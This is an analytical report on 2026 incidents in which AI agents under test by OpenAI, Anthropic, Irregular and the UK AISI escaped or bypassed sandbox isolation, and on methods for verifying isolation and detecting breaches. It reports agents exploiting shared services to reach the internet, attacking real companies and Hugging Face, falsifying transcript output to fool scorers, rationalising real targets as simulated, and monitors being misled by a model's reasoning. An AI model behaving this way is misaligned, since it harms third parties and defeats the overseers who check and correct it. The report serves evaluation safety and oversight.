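AISI noticed the attack on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than in the other two cases, but it depended partly on luck, because an agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI was not watching the test itself as it ran, and the out-of-scope behaviour had started three days before the alert.

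The mistake in this case was to assume that the models would stay within the exercise without being isolated from the internet, so no isolation claim failed. AISI did not tell the models to avoid real people or explain how they were allowed to use the internet, because it had not been clear that models trained to act as their developers intend (alignment training) needed such instructions. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

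Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing. He thought the result was "entirely unsurprising", given that the models' cyber classifiers were also off. His criticism is fair for this test, although AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

### Which cases were sandbox escapes

An escape means getting past a boundary that was in place. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a think tank commentary, describes OpenAI's incident as the first publicly known escape of AI models from an isolated test environment. That description fits how OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but not how they contacted each other, so the table treats each claim separately.

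| Intended isolation | What happened | Boundary | Escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sandboxes from the internet | Agents got through by exploiting flaws in the package store | Broken | Yes |
| OpenAI: sandboxes from internal systems | Agents took over the store and, by July 19, other research systems | Broken | Yes |
| OpenAI: runs from one another | Agents left messages in a store they shared | Absent | No |
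| Anthropic and Irregular: test machines from the internet | The machines had a live connection | Absent | No |
| AISI: agents from its other systems | No agent tried to break out | In place but not attacked | No |
| AISI: no isolation from the internet | Agents used the access AISI had given them | Open | No |

Calling all three cases escapes exaggerates the evidence that models can defeat sandboxes. The tests by Irregular and AISI provide no evidence about how strong a well-built sandbox is. No agent attacked AISI's virtual machines, for example, so we don't know whether they would have held.

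The type of boundary also affects the remedy. OpenAI needed stronger barriers and fewer shared services. Anthropic and Irregular mainly needed to check that the barrier existed. AISI had to decide whether the benefits of open access still justified the risk. A stronger hypervisor would not have prevented the attacks in Irregular's or AISI's tests, because the agents never had to break out of a virtual machine.

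A missing boundary is at least as serious a failure as a broken one. When Anthropic first disclosed its incidents, it stressed that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw while its own had used an open path. That distinction is fair as a description of what the models did to get out, but it also means that Irregular's environments would have failed to contain a much weaker model. The affected companies still lost credentials and data.

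OpenAI's DNS gap in September 2026, a route that its network restrictions missed, does not clearly belong to any of the three categories. The model's use of that route could be called an escape if all the restrictions are treated as one boundary, but if each route is considered separately, there was no boundary there. Under either interpretation, if an isolation claim lists each forbidden route, readers can see which entry was false.

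News reports are less likely to be wrong when they describe what the agents did than when they describe how they got out. The Axios headline *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) would be accurate for all three cases.

### Configuration failures or model behaviour

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to a harness and operations failure than to an alignment failure. The false statement in the prompt led Claude to assume, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's words, that the systems it found were simulated. Anthropic also found it encouraging that its most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real.

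Mistakes by the testers also contributed to the other two cases. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the intended scope. An agent that cannot succeed by the intended method has more reason to try another. The January incident, in which the model attacked after failing to abort its task, suggests that testers should also give agents a working way to stop.

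In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its argument. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it said it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

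The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the run, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. So the model could recognise the evidence but tended to explain it away during the task. In several places, it had also noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

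Other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a prompt that listed the permitted targets might have prevented the incident. The internal research model stopped its attack, which Anthropic found reassuring in July. But when researchers replayed the run, the model usually continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

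Some of the evidence is weak. Anthropic's measurements of the models' internal activity only slightly supported the view that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. In a simulated version of the exercise that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show how often they would attack real systems. Anthropic's revised explanation is more credible because the company had an interest in keeping its first one, which was more favourable to its models.

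AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident. In August, it said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested the model in simulated copies of the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly.

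AISI's original figures also show that configuration cannot explain all of the out-of-scope behavior. All seven models had open internet access, but Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. This was not a controlled comparison. Some models may have been less capable of such attacks, and AISI does not report how the faulty prompts were distributed among them. But AISI found that in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

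OpenAI's agents had the weakest excuse, because their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found that they realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned and says it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training.

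OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Some agents also experimented with altering their transcripts for the same reason. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts for cheating, and the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

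Either better isolation or better behaviour would probably have prevented the harm in most of these incidents, so it makes little sense to ask for a single cause. The two failures still affect an isolation claim differently, because the claim is about what a model of a given ability can do, whatever its goals. A model's bad behaviour therefore does not excuse a false claim. AISI (2026) applies this standard in its October account, where it says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Where testers leave the boundary open, the model's behaviour may be outsiders' main protection, and in AISI's incident this protection was not reliable enough.

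Testers should also be careful about what a prompt says about isolation. If it falsely says there is no internet access, the model has a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Even a true statement may lead the model to do things in a simulation that it would not do elsewhere, which makes the results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did while attacking real systems.

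## Testing a boundary before a run

A tester can gather evidence about a boundary before putting a capable model behind it. A simple check would have exposed the misconfiguration at Irregular, but even a thorough one might have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store. A clean result is strong evidence only if the check was likely to find a gap if there was one. Bertolino and Strigini apply the same idea to software in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, where they informally define a program's "testability" as the probability that it will fail under test if it contains at least one fault.

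For a boundary, let p be the tester's probability, before the check, that a gap exists, and let t be the probability that the check finds a gap if there is one. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a gap falls to

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Suppose p is one half. Passing a check that finds 90% of gaps (t = 0.9) lowers it to about 9%, but passing one that finds only 10% lowers it to just 47%. In practice t is hard to know, and it varies greatly between kinds of check.

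### Reading settings and trying connections

Someone who reads the configuration can check every rule at once, including rules for routes that nobody would think to try. But they could miss a setting's wider effects if they read only the lines about the agent's own container. In METR's Hawk software, a task may use several containers, and giving one of them full internet access also gives the others in that sandbox internet access, except those explicitly set to have no network. Even a perfect reading shows only which rules the software is supposed to enforce, so it can't reveal a bug in the enforcement or a later change.

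A connection test also checks whether the restrictions are enforced. The tester opens a command line inside the sandbox and tries each connection the sandbox is supposed to block, such as to a public website, the developer's internal network, or the sandbox of another attempt. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* warns against treating one failed request as proof of isolation. It recommends trying both a domain name and a numerical IP address, because a filter may block a web request while the name lookup still leaks information outside the sandbox.

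Such tests can make a sandbox look more closed or more open than it is, as METR's manual shows. Some programs, such as the remote login tool ssh, ignore the settings that direct traffic to Hawk's proxy, so they can't reach even a permitted host. If ssh fails, the agent may still get through with another program. In another arrangement, the sandbox's side accepts each connection before the proxy has reached the destination. A scan from inside then finds every port (a numbered entry point on a computer) open, although most don't connect to anything. A tester can avoid both errors by including a connection that should work and aiming the others at an outside server whose log the tester can read.

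Connection tests are easy to repeat before every run, but they check only the routes on the tester's list. OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have passed such a test in early July 2026, because they had no direct connection to the internet and could reach it only through the package store.

### Attacks by experts and by the tested model

Expert attackers look for escape routes that no one has listed. They can read source code, examine the services that sandboxes share, and combine several small weaknesses. An escape proves that a gap exists, but the value of a failed attempt depends on the attackers' skill, time and access, so a report of only "experts found nothing" is hard to use. Repairing the flaws they find does not show that few remain. After OpenAI repaired its package store in early July, agents soon got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in it.

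The tested model is also a suitable attacker, since the isolation claim is about what that model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to have the model analyse the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends probing at length before the evaluation starts, because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs, which would give the model far more chances to find a way out than a brief probe would.

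The second sandbox should use a different kind of barrier, so that one flaw doesn't open both. Testers should also delete the probed sandbox and build a fresh one for the evaluation. Otherwise a file the model left behind or a setting it changed may help a later run.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets an outsider check whether a tester is running the software described in an isolation claim without visiting the machine. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

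In the usual form, the attester is a computer whose processor can set aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment.

1. As software loads into the protected area, the processor computes a measurement of it. This is typically a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that ties it to genuine hardware.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value for the approved software.

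A match between the software's measurement and an approved reference value is evidence that the machine launched the approved software on genuine hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the protected area's implementation, an up-to-date list of reference values, and trust in the hardware maker. A match doesn't show that the software is sound, because a proxy with a serious flaw will still match if that version was approved.

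Outsiders also need a reference value they can trust. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes using such hardware for AI audits, explains that they must be able to rebuild the software and get the same measurement. Otherwise, they can tell that some fixed software is running, but not which. Most users lack the time and expertise to audit the source code and compile it, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce such software. The hardware can fail too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the signing keys on one generation of AMD server processors.

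Attestation is also poorly suited to sandboxes. Engineers designed these protected areas to keep a program safe from the computer it runs on, so they treat the host's operating system and hypervisor as untrusted and usually leave them out of the measurement. A sandbox is meant to protect what is outside it from the program, and its boundary often consists of that same hypervisor and network rules set elsewhere. Attesting the agent's virtual machine would show what started inside the boundary but little about the boundary itself. Running the filtering proxy in a protected area and including its rules in the measurement would be more useful. An outsider could then confirm which rules the proxy had loaded, though not that all traffic went through it.

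### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It had concluded that it was relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The practices cover cyber tests that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

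By default, a cyber test must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

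The rule requiring a check before every evaluation most directly addresses what went wrong at Irregular. Anthropic's published text doesn't specify how to do the check. Reading a settings file might satisfy the rule, but trying the forbidden connections would give stronger evidence of isolation, and the supervised probing described above would give stronger evidence still.

Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved in principle, which removes one reason for agents to look for other routes. This is simple if the task's author has a working solution. It is harder for a benchmark with many unsolved tasks, such as ExploitGym, because a task that every model fails may be impossible or just very difficult. Removing all unsolved tasks would also remove those best suited to measuring a stronger model.

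Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction remains correct whether or not the model has internet access, unlike the false claim in the Irregular tests. It also makes a violation easier to recognise, but it doesn't enforce the limit, and OpenAI's agents disregarded their instructions.

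Finally, evaluators should monitor each run and end it if the model leaves the stated scope, in case the earlier checks missed something.

### What a clean record proves

After a series of trials in which no agent got out, a tester can calculate how high the escape rate might still be. Suppose each trial has the same probability r of an escape and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials are all clean is then (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

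(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. They give it for n above 30.

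| Clean trials | Upper bound on the escape rate | Expected escapes in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

A thousand clean trials are therefore still consistent with an escape rate of 0.3%, or 30 escapes in 10,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these trials can't establish that. The last row shows that keeping the chance of even one escape in 10,000 runs at about 1% would take three million full trials without an escape. Few testers could afford that many. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found the same obstacle in safety-critical software. It concluded that nobody could then validate extremely high dependability for systems that rely on complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence.

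*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, asks of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to sandboxes. If monitoring detects only a fraction d of escapes, the bound for n apparently clean trials rises to 3/(nd). If it detects half of them, the escape rate could still be as high as 0.6% after a thousand such trials. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, so it had little basis for calling its earlier runs clean.

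The length of the trials also matters, because long runs made OpenAI's model more likely to probe its sandbox. So a thousand one-hour trials are weak evidence about a 30-hour run.

### Runs that share a service or a flaw

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, points out that counting episodes separately does not make them independent. A thousand trials run in one afternoon may all use the same firewall rules. They would then give a thousand observations of the model but only one of the rules, and no evidence about a faulty version that somebody loads the following week.

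A shared service creates a worse problem, because one agent's discovery can help all the others. Suppose each run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a flaw in a package store. There is about an 82% chance that a thousand trial runs will all be clean. If 10,000 independent runs follow, testers should expect two escapes. But if the runs take place one after another, and the first agent to find the flaw leaves instructions in the store that every later agent follows, the expected number of escapes rises to about 5,700.

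Real agents wouldn't all follow the instructions, but the difference is large enough that the 3/n bound can be badly wrong for runs that share a service. In OpenAI's incident, one agent similarly shared the credentials it had found. In such a case, the bound applies at most to the first discovery, not to the total number of escapes.

Many escapes also take several steps, and then the risk depends on whether agents keep their progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent at each step of a task from a prepared state. Its example uses a published record in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four steps. From this record, the paper calculates how many single-step attempts could be allowed while keeping the probability of completing the whole task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.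 The task was not a sandbox escape, but the same calculation applies to one.

The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each step it has completed. A service that stores notes, tools or stolen keys between runs brings a test closer to the second case, because a later agent can start where an earlier one stopped.

Both figures also assume that no hidden cause links the attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed with probability r. If a single hidden condition decides whether all attempts succeed, an agent that gets one try at each step completes both with probability r, rather than the r² expected if the attempts were independent. Similarly, a flaw shared by two barriers can defeat both at once.

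### "It did not get out, so it cannot"

After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. These findings are useful evidence of what happened, but much weaker evidence of what the models could have done.

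A model may have a clean record because it never tried to escape. A model that could escape whenever it tried, but tried in only one run out of 2,000, would have about a 61% chance of producing a thousand clean runs. How often an agent tries also depends on its task. Unsolved tasks dominated OpenAI's message board, so a clean record on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones. Telling the model to escape, as Anthropic's probing procedure does, addresses much of this problem.

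However, a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose. Singh proves that if an adversary behaves exactly like a normal system until the evaluator approves it, and changes only afterwards, no finite test before approval, however strict, can tell the two apart. The expected additional harm grows with the number of unobserved runs after approval. Singh's adversary is somebody who interferes with the system from outside, so the proof doesn't show that present-day models hide their abilities. But the same reasoning applies to any model that can reliably tell a test from a real run. The remedy is to keep monitoring the system after approval and to be able to withdraw that approval.

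If a model deliberately fails to escape, its own probing and its record of clean runs make the environment look more secure than it is. But the model doesn't affect the results when a person reads the network rules, tries the forbidden connections or attacks the hypervisor. Testers who have reason to distrust a model should therefore rely more on checks that don't need its cooperation.

The model's successor may also be more capable, so a low escape rate doesn't carry over to it. But if a weaker model escaped, a stronger one probably can too.

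### When a result expires

OpenAI concluded from its incident that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. According to its report, gaps often come from human error, from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from an engineer who doesn't realise that a change affects security. The table lists the checks a tester should repeat after three kinds of event.

| Event | Repeat | May still be valid |
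|---|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the old one | Probing by the model; clean trials | Reading of the settings; connection tests |
| A changed configuration | Reading of the settings; connection tests; attacks on anything the change affects | Attacks on parts that the change can't affect |
| A newly found flaw in a component | Attacks on that component, after repairing or replacing it | Reading of the settings; connection tests, if the repair left the rules alone |

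A test result can become outdated even if the tester does nothing. On July 19, OpenAI's agents discovered that the Linux kernel on their machine had a recently published flaw. They retrieved the published attack, adapted it and took control of the machine. An expert who had examined the same kernel before anyone knew of the flaw could truthfully have reported finding nothing.

Software updates can change a configuration without anybody noticing. Hawk guards against this by rejecting any sandbox setting that its developers haven't reviewed, according to METR. If an update to the underlying software adds a new option, a task can't use it until someone has considered its effects.

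OpenAI's August plan is to test continuously. The company is developing tools that use its own models to check regularly whether the security properties of its research environments still hold. The tests cover software components, supporting services and configuration. Automated probes check whether the controls work. When OpenAI published the plan, its security staff were carrying out the first assessments through existing processes, and the company was working towards agents that attack its systems continuously with less human direction.

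Frequent testing shortens the time a gap can go unnoticed. If a gap appears at a random moment and the next test is certain to find it, it goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between tests, which is three and a half days with weekly tests and 30 minutes with hourly ones. But repetition helps much less with a kind of flaw that an automated attacker can't recognise, because the attacker will miss it every time. OpenAI therefore still needs outside experts and different attack methods. The attacking agents also need their own containment, because their task is to break out.

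## Finding out afterwards whether isolation held

Checks before a run cannot cover everything an agent will try, so testers also need to examine the run's records afterwards. Different people control these records, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may be able to change some of them.

### What each record can show

| Record | Who controls it | What it can show | Could the tested model alter it? |
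|---|---|---|---|
| Network log at the outer edge of the test environment | The tester or its cloud provider | Which outside computers a machine contacted, when, and how much data passed | Only by taking over the equipment that keeps the log |
| Log of a shared service, such as a package store | The tester | Requests, files and new accounts | Yes, if it becomes an administrator of the service |
| Alerts from security software | The tester's security staff | Unusual activity on a computer or by an account | It may prevent new alerts from a computer it controls, but cannot recall old ones |
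| Transcript | Whoever runs the harness | The model's reasoning, its requests and the replies it received | It can falsify the replies if it controls the sandbox; changing a stored copy kept elsewhere is much harder |
| Log files inside the sandbox | In practice, the agent | Commands and errors | Yes |
| Victim's records | The owner of the affected system | What happened to that system | Yes, on any system it takes over |

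A network log is usually the best evidence for checking a claim that a sandbox had no internet access, because it lists connections. It shows much less about what the agent was doing. In the UK institute's incident, staff learned from the network alert only that data was leaving through Tor. According to AISI, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and through that review found the malicious code the agent had proposed on GitHub.

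Network logs are harder to interpret when traffic passes through a shared service. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the company's package store, so a log at the network's outer edge would have shown their connections as coming from the store, which had legitimate reasons to contact outside servers. In its investigation, Hugging Face found the store's hostname and an account on an outside storage platform where the agents had kept files. OpenAI had separately found the same account, which helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same attack.

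The store's own records are weaker evidence because agents had become its administrators. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. METR studied the agents' message board from a copy OpenAI made that day. It saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. However, by July 19 agents had gained control of the cluster that ran the store, so METR could not rule out that they had changed some messages before OpenAI made the copy.

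Reports from victims are independent of the tester, but a victim has to notice the attack first. The two companies that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed theirs. Someone may also detect part of an attack without tracing it to a test. PyPI automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search in July.

A victim's system can also contain traces of other runs. While attacking a real company, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", an apparent reference to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects other AI instances left them.

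### Altered transcripts in the OpenAI incident

OpenAI's agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read them. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined expressed clear interest in tampering. Some edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, which had no effect on the transcripts OpenAI stored elsewhere. Others found ways to return false output or to make one command appear to run while a different one ran.

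METR found clear evidence of such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the examples it found were small, easily recognised tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some tampering it knew about from other evidence. More skilful tampering would also be harder to find.

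OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This appears to contradict METR, which found false output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a stored log. An agent that controls the sandbox can send back a false reply, which the harness records as the command's output. An unaltered log can therefore still be wrong about what happened in the sandbox. METR found many false replies but no case in which an agent successfully changed an earlier entry in the transcripts it received.

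The accounts conflict if OpenAI means that its graders and monitors saw a true record of every command. Both could be right if those systems used another record that METR did not have, but METR guesses that a model grading the runs would have read transcripts like the ones METR examined. Neither report settles this. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of its investigation. For anyone using transcripts as evidence, METR's finding deserves more weight because it describes specific false entries.

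The transcripts are still useful despite the false entries. An agent had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and it could not use the method to receive output that the transcript didn't show. A reader with the full transcript could therefore find where the entries became unreliable. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers sometimes reset, and some transcripts ended early.

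To estimate how much its transcripts were missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity. Testers could check other searches in the same way, for example by picking outside connections at random from a network log and seeing how many of them a search of the transcripts had found.

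### Anthropic's two searches

Records are useful only if someone reads them. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly before July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes "a few interactions" with its test environments in which internet access was unintentionally available and models took offensive actions in the real world.

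In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. It used AI agents to search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but they missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, and then found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts.

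The July result gives a rate of

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 / 23,500.

This is the share of searched runs in which Anthropic found an attack on a real system, not the probability that an agent with an open connection will attack someone. Many of the 141,006 runs may never have had a live connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. In the UK institute's incident, where every agent had internet access, 10 of 122 runs went out of scope, or about one in 12. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast shows how much the rate depends on which runs are counted. Four of Anthropic's six runs repeated the same evaluation and attacked the same company, so the six were not independent cases.

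Adding the January run to get 7 in 141,006 would be wrong, because the July search did not cover that run. The correct total would have to include every run that search missed.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, through roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). The search had two stages:

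1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It identified the same four incidents again and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done the second stage by hand. At one minute per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, and the transcript of a run that lasted many hours would take far longer than a minute to read.

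### What "no other cases" means

Anthropic's conclusion covers only cases of "similar or worse severity", so the wider search does not show that all the other sandboxes were closed. An agent that opened one public web page and did nothing else would not meet that threshold, even though it would disprove a claim that its sandbox had no internet access.

The result also depends on the search's recall, the fraction of real cases that it finds. Call this r. In a search with two stages, a case has to pass both. If the initial scan flags 90% of real cases and the review recognises 80% of those, then

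r = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Transcripts that never enter the search lower the recall further, and this is what went wrong in July.

Recall changes both the estimated rate and the upper bound. If the July search found only half of the affected runs in its set, about 12 runs were affected, or one in 11,750. For a search that finds nothing, the 3/n bound becomes 3/(nr), where r is the recall. A clean search of 141,006 runs would give a bound of one in 47,000 with perfect recall, one in 23,500 with a recall of one half, and one in 4,700 with a recall of one tenth.

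For a claim about cyber tests, n should include only cyber runs under comparable conditions, not all 481 million transcripts. With perfect recall, finding nothing in the full collection would put the bound at about one in 160 million, but that figure would mean little. The collection also includes other work that may have given the model much less reason to attack anything, and a single run can produce several subagent transcripts.

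The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which gives a rough check on its recall. If the search finds each incident independently with probability r, it finds all four with probability r⁴, which is 5% when r is about 0.47. The result is therefore consistent with a search that misses about half of all such incidents. If there were two further incidents, a search with a recall of one half would miss both 25% of the time. If there were four, it would miss all four about 6% of the time.

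Finding "no other cases" is therefore good evidence that the transcripts Anthropic searched don't contain many similar incidents, but one or two could remain. Even this conclusion may be too optimistic, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like before it began the wider search. Recall could be much lower for an unfamiliar kind of breach. If two sandboxes exchanged messages through shared hardware, for example, there might be no web address for the initial scan to flag. Anthropic could measure recall more directly by adding artificial transcripts of many kinds of breach and counting how many the search finds.

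### AI reviewers can make the same mistake as the model

Searches of this size depend on AI models as reviewers. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after a run, on the incidents it had found. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the same transcript.

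Removing the reasoning from a transcript does not always help a monitor detect an attack. In the attack by Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor flagged only what the model wrote after noticing that it had caused harm, and none of the commands or their results. Without the reasoning, it would have missed the incident. Testers could run a monitor on each transcript both with and without the reasoning, at roughly twice the cost. The review stage of Anthropic's wider search found the Mythos 5 attack, so the model's account did not prevent detection in that case.

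METR had similar problems in its investigation of OpenAI's incident. Over six days, it used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. The AI reviewers overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. One reviewer described an agent's deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious.

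METR noticed no deliberate lying by the reviewers but was not confident it would have detected any. It thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors, but people could not have covered the material in the six days available.

### Searches by METR and AISI

Other testers have searched their own records for similar incidents. METR (2026) announced on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Its statement gives neither the number of runs nor the method, so outsiders don't know n or r and cannot calculate a bound. It also leaves open whether any agent reached the internet without permission but did no harm there.

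AISI reviewed all 122 runs from its July test using automated scanning and expert reading. It also began auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. AISI announced this audit in its August report but gave no results. The audit matters because earlier tests of this kind also had open internet access and no purpose-built monitoring.

### How long detection took

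The table measures the delay from the start of each attack until the tester recognised that its own agents were responsible.

| Case | Attack began | Tester recognised it | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | An alert about network traffic |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | An alert about unusual account activity, followed by matching credentials |
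| Anthropic and Irregular: earliest of the first three incidents | April | July 24 | About 3 months | A search of transcripts |
| Anthropic and Irregular: fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Transcripts gathered for METR |

In the two faster cases, automated systems outside the sandbox raised an alert before anyone at the testing organisation suspected the agents. In the other two, the transcripts already existed, but Anthropic searched them only after OpenAI announced its own incident. According to METR, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after the attack began and a week before OpenAI recognised its part in it.

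An alert shortens the delay only if someone understands what it means. OpenAI's agents first took administrator control of the package store on June 26. Responders recognised the takeover nine days later, which was eight days after the first alert.

Unusual activity is especially easy to overlook in an organisation that tests AI models. In March 2026, an outside attacker stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR says the theft did not stand out because its staff were accustomed to very heavy usage and to strange errors, many of them spurious. The key also had no spending limit to cut the attacker off.

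Even a three-day delay in detection is too long to prevent serious harm. OpenAI found that its agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A search after the run can show what happened and let the tester warn victims, but only monitoring during the run can stop an attack.

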